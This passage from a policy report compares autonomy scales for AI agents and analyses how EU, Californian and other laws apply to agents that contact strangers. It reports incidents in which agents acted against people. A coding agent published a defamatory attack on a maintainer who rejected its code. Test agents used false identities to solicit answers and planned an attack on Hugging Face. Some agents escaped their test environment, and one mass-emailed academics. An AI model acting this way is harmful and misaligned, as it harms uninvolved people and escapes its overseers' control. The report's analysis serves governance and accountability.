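Even if MJ Rathbun's operator released a complete log showing that nobody had ordered the attack on Shambaugh, a reviewer would still need a way to compare the agent with others. Researchers have built autonomy scales for this, and agents rated at higher levels usually need closer monitoring or tighter limits.

### Undersea vehicles and cars

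In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, at MIT, published ten levels of automation for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace the idea from these levels to the driving levels of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which have influenced regulation and industry practice. At SAE level 0 a person does all the driving. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4 nobody has to take over while those conditions hold, and at level 5 the car needs no driver anywhere.

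Driving is one known task, so a scale of driving automation only has to describe how the person and the machine divide it. The SAE levels can leave out pedestrians because traffic law protects them whoever is driving. An agent with an email account may have no fixed task, and the strangers it writes to have no protection as well established as traffic law.

### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user. They name each of their five levels after what the user still does:

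- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request. (This is narrower than the usual sense of whoever runs the agent.)
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. Both sides plan and work, and the user can take over at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences or expert advice.
- At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for something consequential.
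- At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise intervene.

They mainly argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. A developer can run the same model with the same tools at any of the five levels. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has high autonomy and low agency.

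On this scale, the "user" is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another agent. Shambaugh never asked MJ Rathbun for anything, so he has none of the five roles and counts as part of the agent's surroundings, like a website.

That omission affects how the scale would work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose testing agents with a user standing by. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails, the user gives more help in each round until the agent succeeds often enough, and the least help it needed determines its level. Suppose two agents get stuck on the same bug. One asks its user, while the other emails the library's maintainer, who spends half an hour explaining the fix. The second agent needed no help from its user, so it gets the higher level, and the maintainer's half hour doesn't appear in the result.

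Similarly, OpenAI's test agents used the July message board to ask each other for help with exercises they couldn't solve. An agent can therefore rank higher on this scale by asking strangers for help.

### Knowing when to hand over

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the driving levels to robots and agents that work alongside people. A factory arm that repeats fixed motions is at L0, and a grammar checker that only suggests corrections is at L1. A robot vacuum at L2 handles a well-defined part of a job. A surgical robot at L3 stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if it meets unexpected bleeding. A warehouse robot at L4 has full autonomy inside a fenced area, though supervisors can override it. The L5 example is a digital agronomist that runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest without oversight.

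To move from L2 to L3, an agent has to recognise when a situation is beyond its competence. Shapira and colleagues, including Mirsky, had trouble placing their OpenClaw agents for this reason. The agents installed software and rewrote their own configuration, which are actions suited to L4, but they had an L2 level of understanding and couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their operators. A single level would not show that gap, which is probably the most important thing to know about these agents.

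Mirsky focuses mainly on useful disobedience, such as a guide dog's refusal to lead its handler into traffic. The scale therefore assumes that any agent above L0 keeps to a "persistent mission" and stays committed to cooperating with its human teammates. Extraneous contact has no obvious place on this scale because, by definition, it serves no assigned task.

Instrumental contact can appear at almost any level of autonomy. One of Mirsky's examples of disobedience at L1, one step from the bottom of the scale, is Electric Elves, an early office system that could reschedule meetings without asking when its user was unavailable. Rescheduling a meeting affects everyone invited to it. The low placement is reasonable for a scale of independence, but it means that a low level does not guarantee that an agent won't affect other people.

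### Four dimensions instead of one

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives each agent four scores. One is autonomy (A.0 to A.5), which closely follows the levels of driving automation. Another is goal complexity (GC.0 to GC.5), which rises with an agent's ability to break a goal into parts and balance them. Its top level is for agents that can generate their own goals. A third is generality (G.0 to G.5), which covers the range of tasks an agent can handle.

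Their remaining dimension, efficacy, comes closest to accounting for other people. It combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. An agent with intermediate impact scores E.2 in a simulation, E.3 in a "mediated" environment and E.4 in the physical world. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who read its output and decide what to do.

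The matrix gives effects that depend on a human intermediary a lower score than physical ones. This makes sense for an adviser, because the user asked for advice and can ignore a bad suggestion. It makes less sense when an agent writes to strangers, because the harm may be the agent's pressure on the intermediary. Shambaugh was the intermediary for MJ Rathbun, which needed him to reopen its submission, and he was also the person it attacked.

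One of the published profiles does consider third parties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving car A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2, partly because its movements have real consequences for passengers and other vehicles. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3. That profile shows that the model can act through other software, but not whether it uses that ability to organise a calendar or to email a professor.

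### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *Separating Capability from Permission* that most scales confuse an agent's abilities with its authority. People in organisations are used to separating the two, since an employee may be able to sign a contract and still need approval. The team reviews AI systems at ExxonMobil before deployment.

They rate capability from C1, a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. Permission has its own levels:

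| Permission | Informal name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Calls the agent for each small task |
| A2 | Instructions on | Gets advice and carries out every action personally |
| A3 | Eyes on | Supervises actions, which need approval, a way to undo them or another safeguard |
| A4 | Mind on | Sets goals and limits in advance, without approving each step |
| A5 | Mind off | Sets policies and lets the agent decide within them |

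A system's capability determines the highest permission level it can have. Reviewers start at that level and assess whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they lower the permission by one level and assess the risk again. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

One of ExxonMobil's own systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It rates C4, but the company runs it at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It rates C3, but the company limits it to giving advice (A2) because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well.

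This is an improvement for assessors, who can now record that an agent is able to email anyone but is permitted to email only its operator. But they can still assign a level without recording this. An agent at A4 works within limits that people set in advance, and it stays at A4 whether or not those limits cover contact with strangers.

A single permission level is also awkward for an agent that does several kinds of work. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a repository as reversible, and Shambaugh could close MJ Rathbun's submission in a moment, but he couldn't make people forget an article they had already read. An agent that both submits code and publishes articles needs either one permission level strict enough for publishing or a separate level for each kind of act.

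### A scale with a social dimension

Of the scales discussed here, only Presgraves's Autonomous Agency Scale, published in July 2026, scores social behaviour separately, as one of seven dimensions. Among the other six, cognitive autonomy is whether a system processes anything without a prompt, and temporal persistence is whether its memory and identity last between sessions. Environmental agency covers how it perceives its surroundings and uses tools. Creative agency covers making and publishing work that nobody asked for. Self-awareness means that the system has an accurate model of its own abilities and state, which does not imply consciousness. Goal formation ranges from breaking down an assigned task to pursuing the system's own objectives.

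The seventh dimension, social agency, covers reaching out to people, modelling their emotions and enforcing boundaries in a relationship. As in the other dimensions, a rater assigns the highest level whose test the system passes.

| Level | Name | General meaning | Test for social agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dormant | Does nothing without direct input | No social activity |
| 1 | Responsive | Reacts only to explicit triggers | Socialises only as a persona answering prompts |
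| 2 | Conditioned | Follows preset rules or schedules | Reaches out on a schedule or by rule |
| 3 | Contextual | Adapts to its environment and state | Adjusts its manner to the history of the interaction |
| 4 | Self-directed | Acts from its internal state | Enforces boundaries and starts contact unprompted |
| 5 | Sovereign | Sets and revises its own goals | Manages relationships indistinguishable from human ones |

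Each dimension gets an "Active" score for periods when a user has given the system a task or is talking to it, and an "Ambient" score for idle periods. Presgraves separated them because an earlier version of the scale had hidden the fact that many agents show a lot of initiative during a task and none between tasks.

To reach level 4 when idle, a system has to pass a trigger-removal test. The rater considers a period with no prompt, no scheduled run and no outside event. The system passes if it still acts and the activity comes from its internal state. If it does nothing, it can score at most 3. Idle activity that comes from a schedule scores 2, and a response adapted to an outside event scores 3.

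No agent could pass the test if it were taken literally, so the result depends on Presgraves's rule that a clock isn't a trigger if it only gives the system time to run. If an OpenClaw agent's heartbeat counts as a trigger, removing it silences the agent. If the heartbeat counts only as time to run, a message the agent writes from its own notes might score a 4.

The literal version is still a useful experiment. An operator could switch off the timer, hold back incoming messages and see whether the agent still sends anything, which would show whether those controls are enough to stop it. But it is a poor measure of independence, because people also do most things in response to a clock or to someone speaking to them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives a better criterion, under which an autonomous agent may receive outside input as long as it remains the main place where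 decisions are made. In the coding example, the reviewer's comment prompted the agent to act, but the agent chose to email the reviewer's colleagues.

### The six social scores

Presgraves scored six systems. Airi is a companion, built to maintain a relationship with a person. Hermes, Manus and Claude Code are agents that carry out tasks, and ChatGPT and Siri are consumer assistants. The averages in the table cover all seven dimensions.

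| System | Social, engaged | Social, idle | Average, engaged | Average, idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | 4 | 4 | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes | 1 | 1 | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 1 | 0 | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 1 | 0 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1 | 0 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Presgraves built Airi and was the only rater, as the paper discloses, so nobody knows whether a second rater would agree. The paper also discloses that Airi's scores come from about eleven months of direct interaction, while the others are provisional and come mostly from public documentation as of May 2026.

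Airi's lead when idle also depends on the rule about clocks. Presgraves says a rater who rejected the rule would cap the affected idle scores at 2. If the cap applied to all six dimensions where Airi scored 4, its idle average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes.

Even if every social score is correct, the scores provide little information. No system scored 2 or 3, so the dimension only separates one companion from the other systems, and its middle levels have not yet described a real system. Presgraves also reports that none of the six systems forms new relationships. Airi apparently scored 4 for contact with people it already knew, which is very different from emailing a stranger.

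Averaging the seven scores can hide social behaviour. An agent that scored 4 for social agency when idle and 0 for everything else would have an idle average of 0.57, the same as Claude Code, whose idle social score is 0. Presgraves rightly advises readers to look at the separate scores.

### Placing MJ Rathbun

Three of the five scales predate MJ Rathbun, and placing it on any of them takes some judgement. Most of the facts about it come from the unverified statement in the AI Incident Database, where the operator describes their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision".

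| What the scale measures | MJ Rathbun's place | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's role | Level 5, or 4 on a strict reading | The operator read the blog and left the replies to the agent |
| Independence from a human teammate | L4 in its actions, nearer L2 in its judgement | The agent didn't stop to ask before publishing the attack |
| Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | A.4 or A.5, E.3, GC.4, G.3 | It worked alone on a broad job and acted through other people |
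| Capability and permission | C4 or C5, run at A4 or A5 | The operator set an open-ended goal and approved no steps |
| Social agency when idle | 2 for its reminders, 3 for the article | A schedule or an outside event set off the contact |

The operator was an observer (level 5) on the user-role scale in almost every respect, and used the blog as a kind of activity log. Strictly, a level 5 user cannot give the agent any input, but this operator sent it short messages. Level 4 doesn't fit well either, because when the agent brought comments to the operator, the operator told it not to ask.

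That instruction also makes Mirsky's scale harder to apply. An agent reaches L3 by recognising when to hand over to a person, but MJ Rathbun's operator had discouraged the agent from handing over. Its failure to ask about the article may reflect either poor judgement or obedience to the operator.

The agent's four-part profile differs from that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools only in its higher autonomy score. An agent that fixed bugs all week and never mentioned anyone could have the same profile. The Decoder reports that the agent in this case ran on an isolated virtual machine. The isolation protected the operator's computer but not Shambaugh, because the agent also had its own accounts, so it doesn't justify a lower efficacy score.

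Separating capability from permission gives the most useful classification of MJ Rathbun, because it is the only one in the table that makes the set-up look like a mistake. Zheng and colleagues note that some people may consider systems like OpenClaw close to C5. They also argue that an agent should never have more permission than its organisation is prepared to be accountable for. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator had accepted very little accountability, so the agent should have been running well below A4 under that rule.

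Presgraves's scale gives the low result. The agent's scheduled checks are rule-following, which is level 2. The article is level 3 because the agent wrote it in response to an outside event, the rejection, and drew on the history of the dispute. The attack fails the trigger-removal test for level 4 because it wouldn't have happened without the rejection, though a generous rater could argue for level 4 because nobody could have predicted it from an instruction to blog frequently.

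It is also unclear whether MJ Rathbun was ever idle. Presgraves defines an idle period as one with no user-initiated task under way, and the agent's task of fixing bugs in scientific software never ends. If the agent was always engaged, the trigger-removal test does not apply, and the rater would have to use the engaged score. Presgraves concedes that, for this score, there is no strict way to tell self-direction from sophisticated rule-following.

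The operator told the agent to set its own reminders and answer without asking. This removed a person from the process, which raises the agent's autonomy level on the scale that measures supervision, but it also meant that much of the agent's later activity came from a schedule, which lowers its level on the scale that measures self-initiation.

The Moltbook timing study creates a similar conflict because Li calls regular posting autonomous, while Presgraves calls it conditioned. Li would see an agent that posts whenever someone mentions it as human-influenced, but Presgraves would rank that agent higher than one that posts every four hours.

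ColonistOne's idle score would be even lower. It runs only when Parnell starts a session, so it would score 0, the same as Claude Code, even though it emailed strangers over a summer.

### Who received it, and did they agree?

The scales disagree because they measure different things. The user-role scale and the permission levels measure how much supervision an agent has or should have. Mirsky's scale measures supervision and, at least from L3 upwards, competence. The capability levels measure almost only competence. Presgraves measures self-initiation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cover supervision, competence and the size of an agent's effects.

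Suppose ColonistOne had emailed only people who had signed up for news from The Colony, and nothing else about it had changed. Parnell would have supervised it just as loosely, and it would have had the same tools, skills and initiative. Its place on all five scales would be the same, even though the professor who complained to Parnell would have had no reason to complain.

An agent's level on these scales does not depend on whether it contacts its operator, a customer or a stranger, whether the recipient agreed to be contacted, how many people it writes to, or whether it stops when they object.

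The social dimension doesn't cover respect for objections. It includes boundaries, but only those the system enforces on others, and has no test for whether it respects anyone else's. A rater could plausibly have counted ColonistOne's email criticising a professor's "escalation strategy" towards level 4. MJ Rathbun's instruction not to stand down would also raise its score. This is acceptable in a measure of self-direction, but an assessor who read a high social score as a sign of good social conduct would be badly misled.

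Shapira and colleagues come closer to identifying what is missing when they say that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom an agent serves, whom it deals with, who else its actions might affect and what it owes to each. Their criticism is of the agents, but it applies equally to the scales, because an assessor could fill in every level for an agent without naming anyone it might write to.

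### Should a scale measure only one thing?

There is a good case for leaving social behaviour out of autonomy scales, because a scale that combined it with supervision would be hard to interpret. A closely supervised agent that emails strangers and an unsupervised one that emails nobody might both be rated level 3, though they need entirely different controls. Presgraves's averages already show how much information can be lost in a combined number.

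Much of the recent work on scales has separated measures for this reason. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy and agency as independently adjustable. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* builds on their levels and assigns reversibility to agency, because whether anyone can undo an action doesn't depend on who approved it. An email is just as hard to take back if the operator read it before it was sent. By the same reasoning, the recipient's consent should be a separate measure, since the operator can't consent on the recipient's behalf.

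At the lowest levels, supervision indirectly covers social behaviour, because a person who approves every action sees every email before it goes out. At level 4, the agent asks only about consequential actions, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang acknowledge that agents may struggle to tell which actions those are. A polite question to an ecologist doesn't look consequential. Even if the agent had asked, an operator who liked the emails, as Parnell did, would have approved them.

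The defence works for the scales themselves, but not for treating an agent's level on one of them as a complete classification for deployment. Liu, Saxena and Asthana avoid this by making the user-role level only one input to their risk rating. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's proposal for autonomy certificates is more likely to encourage this use. Independent bodies would issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, and developers would renew them whenever the agent's tools or environment change.

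Giving a level 5 coding agent an email account would count as a change of tools, so its developer would have to apply for a new certificate. The examiners would find that the agent still finishes its work without its user, and they could correctly certify it at level 5 again, even though it can now email anyone.

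## Which legal categories apply to an agent that starts contacting others?

Autonomy certificates are only a proposal, but several laws already sort AI systems into categories and attach duties to them. This section applies those laws to two agents from the earlier cases. MJ Rathbun, a hobbyist's coding agent, published an attack on a volunteer. ColonistOne, a marketing agent, wrote to academics about their research. MJ Rathbun's operator is anonymous, and ColonistOne's operator, Jack Parnell, lives in England. To allow comparison, this section assumes that each law has jurisdiction over both operators.

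### What the EU AI Act means by purpose

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and releases it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, so an agent's operator is usually its deployer. The provider is not necessarily the company that supplied the model, referred to here as the "model company".

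Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The agent's later behavior doesn't change this purpose, so a coding agent that starts a quarrel still has coding as its intended purpose.

The same article defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This definition fits an agent that reads a malicious instruction on Moltbook and follows it. It fits less well when an agent emails a reviewer's colleagues because a review has stalled, since no person misused the agent and no other system misled it. "Misuse" normally requires someone to use a thing wrongly, so a lawyer could argue only by straining the word that the emails qualify because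 they resulted from the reviewer's silence, which was foreseeable human behaviour.

The definition matters mainly for high-risk systems, whose providers must assess foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore high-risk even if it never writes to anyone. Programming and marketing aren't on the list, and writing to 2,000 strangers about ecology doesn't make an agent high-risk either.

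The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the regulation postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026.

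### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is more relevant to unrequested messages. It covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". Providers must design these systems so that people are informed they are interacting with an AI, unless that is obvious.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover any agent that is capable of interacting with people while carrying out its tasks, and coding agents are among the examples. A single exchange is enough, even if the agent starts it. The guidelines therefore cover most of the agents that a literal reading of "intended" would exclude. The provider of a coding agent, for instance, intends it to write code for its user and may never have imagined it arguing with a maintainer. If the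 provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will meet people, it has to build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever contact is reasonably likely. Mondaq's legal commentary *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) calls the Commission's interpretation a "decisively agentic reading".

The fallback rule matters most for extraneous contact. ColonistOne's letters to researchers were probably not part of its task, so a rule about contact "in the execution of the tasks" might not have covered them. The fallback rule would cover them because it is based on likelihood, and an agent with an email account and the freedom to decide how to use it is quite likely to write to somebody.

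According to the European Commission, an agent must also disclose who it is acting for. This would have helped Shambaugh, who could tell that MJ Rathbun was an AI but not who was running it. This requirement is the part of the Commission's guidelines most open to challenge, because Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively.

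The disclosure duty in Article 50(1) doesn't cover messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main correspondent, though it still applies if human review was merely possible. If Parnell had read and sent each letter himself, the recipients would have had no right under it to know that an AI wrote the letter. The duty also doesn't cover background exchanges between agents whose output isn't meant to reach people, which would exclude the message board on which OpenAI's test agents planned the attack on Hugging Face.

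ColonistOne seems to have met the main requirement of Article 50, since it says each letter disclosed that an AI had written it. One of the Commission's examples of good disclosure is an email with an AI label at the top. Article 50 would not have prevented the email to the professor who complained. It is a rule against deception, so it doesn't limit how many people an agent may write to or require it to stop when they object.

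### Who has to make a home-built agent identify itself?

Article 50(1) binds the provider, and an OpenClaw agent may not have an obvious one. Its operator combines free software, a model from an AI company and some text files. In its guidelines, the European Commission exempts the makers of open-source components that are not themselves AI systems. That plausibly describes OpenClaw, which does nothing until someone connects a model. The Commission also notes that Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models, although it encourages model companies to help. If neither the software's makers nor the model company is the provider, the operator is the remaining candidate.

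A hobbyist may fall outside the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes personal, non-professional use. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, use is professional when someone regularly gains an economic benefit from it or is otherwise engaged in a business, trade or freelance activity. MJ Rathbun's operator called the project a social experiment and isn't known to have earned anything from it.

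However, the exclusion covers only the duties of deployers, and providers have no equivalent. The hobbyist is also a provider if connecting the parts and switching on the result counts as developing a system and putting it into service. The Commission's examples of organisations that build a system for their own use are companies and public authorities, so it is unclear whether a person with a rented server would count.

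It would be reasonable to decide that installing software and writing a persona file does not make someone a provider. But then nobody would have a duty to make the agent identify itself, unless a regulator treated OpenClaw as a complete AI system. In that case its makers would have the duty despite its open-source licence, because Article 50 applies to open-source systems too.

Parnell is more likely to count as a deployer, since promoting a platform looks like business even if it doesn't make money yet. This makes little difference, because Article 50 gives deployers duties only for emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and some published texts. The European Commission doesn't count private correspondence as published.

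The rule on published text fits MJ Rathbun's article. A deployer must label AI-generated text that is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. By the operator's account, nobody reviewed the article. A dispute about who may contribute to widely used scientific software is arguably of public interest, so a company running the same agent would probably have had to label it. The hobbyist who ran it wouldn't have had to, however many people read it, because personal use is exempt. The Commission's examples of such use include individuals who spread deepfakes on social media.

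Data protection law is stricter with hobbyists than the AI Act is. Both exempt purely personal activity, but in *Lindqvist* (2003) the Court of Justice decided that the data protection exemption does not cover publishing people's details on the open internet. An operator could therefore be exempt from the AI Act's labelling duty and still be legally responsible for how the agent used Shambaugh's personal information.

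The same body of law, which Britain has kept in similar form, lets people object to the use of their data. Whoever is using the data must stop using it for direct marketing if the person objects, and needs good reasons to continue other uses. Recipients of ColonistOne's letters could use this right against Parnell. It is one of the few rules that depend on whether the recipient wants to hear from the sender, a factor the autonomy scales leave out.

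### Model companies and researchers

The AI Act also imposes duties on the companies whose models the agents run on. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines.

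These duties apply whichever agent uses the model, even if its operator is a hobbyist. Neither one insulting article nor 2,150 polite letters amounts to large-scale harm, but the duties would become relevant if the same model led thousands of agents to pressure volunteers. To detect that, the model company would have to compare activity across many operators, each of whom sees only one agent. MJ Rathbun's operator made this harder by switching between model companies.

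Research has its own exclusions, which matters because much of the worst conduct so far occurred in tests. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that in October the testing company Trajectory Labs gave agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task. The agents reached the website of Epoch AI, a research non-profit, three times and used false identities to ask its employees for test answers. Epoch AI did not know about the first experiment beforehand.

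If such a test took place in the EU, its legal position would depend on the type of test. The European Commission excludes testing before a system's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Its example is a study of whether people can tell an AI's voice from a human's, which would not work if the AI identified itself. People in such a study have normally agreed to take part, as research ethics require, but Epoch AI's employees had not. Ethical standards and data protection law still apply under the research exclusion, so the employees would have had some protection, though perhaps none from Article 50.

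An operator might defend themselves by calling their agent a "social experiment". That defence would probably fail for MJ Rathbun, because an agent that submits real code to real projects isn't used solely for research.

### Laws about AI companions

Two laws come closer to regulating social behaviour as such. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines them as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The company that offers such a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It has further duties towards minors. (The law calls this company the "operator", which is a different use of the word from the one in this report.)

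SB 243 excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, a business's operations, productivity or technical assistance. A coding or marketing agent seems to fall clearly within that exclusion, but the word "only" could disqualify one that also socializes. Parnell says ColonistOne has made friends among the academics. An agent that keeps up friendships is arguably no longer used only for business, and sustaining a relationship is part of the definition of a companion.

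The argument fails at the next step, because SB 243 regulates companies that make companion chatbots available to users. Parnell didn't offer ColonistOne to the academics as a service; the agent wrote to them. The law therefore gives more protection to someone who chooses to open a companion app than to someone an agent finds and emails on its own.

China's rules on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, have a similar focus. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft covered services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and that engage people emotionally. MJ Rathbun's operator gave it a personality through a persona file, but nobody offered it to the public as an emotional service. This kind of law is more likely to cover the character platform iLands, but it would mainly protect the platform's users, and the people who complained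 about iLands were strangers who received emails from its agents.

These laws apply to products designed for a relationship. That criterion is sensible for addressing loneliness and dependence, the laws' purpose, but it excludes most of the agents in this report, whose operators wanted code, sales or research results.

### Voluntary frameworks

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, applies to agents whatever their job, so organisations can use it without deciding whether an agent is a companion. It advises them to assess and limit risks in advance, make specific people accountable, add technical controls, and give users the information they need to use agents responsibly.

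Parnell could have used this advice before giving ColonistOne an email account. To limit risks in advance, Parnell would have had to decide whom the agent could write to, and a named person would have had to justify 2,150 letters. But the framework is voluntary and written for organisations, so a hobbyist who gives an agent a persona and a server is unlikely to consult it, and a recipient can't enforce it. Its heading on responsibilities covers users, and no heading covers people who never chose to use the agent.

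In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. This work could eventually make it easier to trace an agent to its operator. For now it creates no duties for either test agent, though a court might one day treat a widely accepted standard as evidence of what a careful operator does.

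### Claims against the operator

Someone harmed by an agent can also use laws that don't classify AI. Shambaugh's most obvious claim would be defamation, which in US law requires a false statement of fact about a person, made to others, with some degree of fault. MJ Rathbun's article contained invented facts, which could support Shambaugh's claim. Calling him prejudiced or a gatekeeper is closer to opinion, which US law largely protects.

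Fault would be the difficult part. A private person generally has to show only that the publisher was careless, and giving an agent a combative persona and a blog without reading what it posts looks careless. If a court decided that Shambaugh was a public figure for this dispute, he would have to show that the operator knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An operator who had read nothing could more easily deny that, although deliberately avoiding the truth can count as recklessness. It would be perverse for the law to reward people for not supervising their agents, and courts would have good reason to treat a standing order not to ask as evidence against the operator.

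Negligence is a broader claim, which applies when someone causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. But courts seldom compensate people for annoyance or lost time alone. Even if the recipients of ColonistOne's letters lost a lot of time in total, no single recipient lost enough to make a claim worthwhile.

Spam laws exist to limit this kind of small, widespread burden, but the American CAN-SPAM Act covers messages whose primary purpose is commercial. ColonistOne's pitches to journalists might qualify, but a question about ecology that sells nothing probably doesn't. As an operator in England, Parnell would have to look to British rules on direct marketing, which raise the same question of whether a letter from a marketing agent is marketing if it doesn't promote anything.

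Platform terms assign responsibility more directly. GitHub lets a person set up an account for a machine but makes that person responsible for what it does. Under those terms, MJ Rathbun's operator would be responsible even if the agent acted alone. GitHub can suspend an account that breaks its rules, and Shambaugh can complain to GitHub, but he can't get compensation under the agreement because it is between GitHub and the operator.

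Bruce Schneier, the security expert who received emails from two agents, thinks responsibility is simple. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's article, he compares an agent to a dog that bites someone, where the owner is responsible and can't plead that "the dog went rogue".

Comparing agents to dogs rebuts one excuse but leaves two questions open. The first is whether an owner must have known of the danger to be liable. California holds owners liable for a bite even if the dog had never shown any sign of being dangerous, while the traditional common-law rule required the owner to have known that it was. It also isn't obvious who counts as an agent's owner. Schneier mainly criticizes corporations that deploy agents and then avoid responsibility, but MJ Rathbun's operator was an anonymous hobbyist, and the companies that trained its models were more like breeders. Strict liability for operators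 would at least have applied to the person who chose the persona and left the agent running after the attack.

The table shows how the main rules apply to the two agents, on the assumption that each law reaches both operators.

| Rule | Hobbyist's coding agent | Marketing agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | None; the use isn't listed | None; the use isn't listed |
| EU duty to disclose an AI | Falls on the provider, who may be the hobbyist or nobody | Same uncertainty, but the agent already disclosed it |
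| EU label on published text | None, because the use is personal | None for letters, because they aren't published |
| EU duties on advanced models | On the model companies, for large-scale risks | On the model company, for large-scale risks |
| SB 243 and China's rules | Probably none | Probably none, despite the friendships |
| Singapore's framework and NIST | No legal duty | No legal duty |
| European data protection | Operator probably answers for details in the article | Operator must deal with objections |
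| Defamation | Possible claim against the operator | No apparent claim |
| Negligence | Possible, but hard to win without further harm | Very weak |

### California's complaint against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office relies on a law against unfair competition and on the law of public nuisance, neither of which mentions AI.

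In its unfair competition claim, California alleges in part that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant monitoring while it removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The nuisance claim is about danger to the public. As IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains, a public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, and California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

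This approach avoids the attribution problem. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The state doesn't need to dispute that. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks, and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. On this argument, a company can be at fault for an act it didn't order or predict in detail if it knew that kind of act might happen.

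The same reasoning could eventually affect ordinary operators. In February 2026, MJ Rathbun's operator could plausibly claim never to have heard of an agent attacking someone who rejected its code. Such cases have since received ten months of publicity, so a court should find that excuse less convincing from anyone who sets up a similar agent now.

OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on either side's account.

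The fines may matter less than the orders California wants. The state is asking for $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be about $400,000. Counting every misleading statement or every person misled would make the total far higher. An injunction could change how OpenAI tests agents, and the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

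### Is general law enough?

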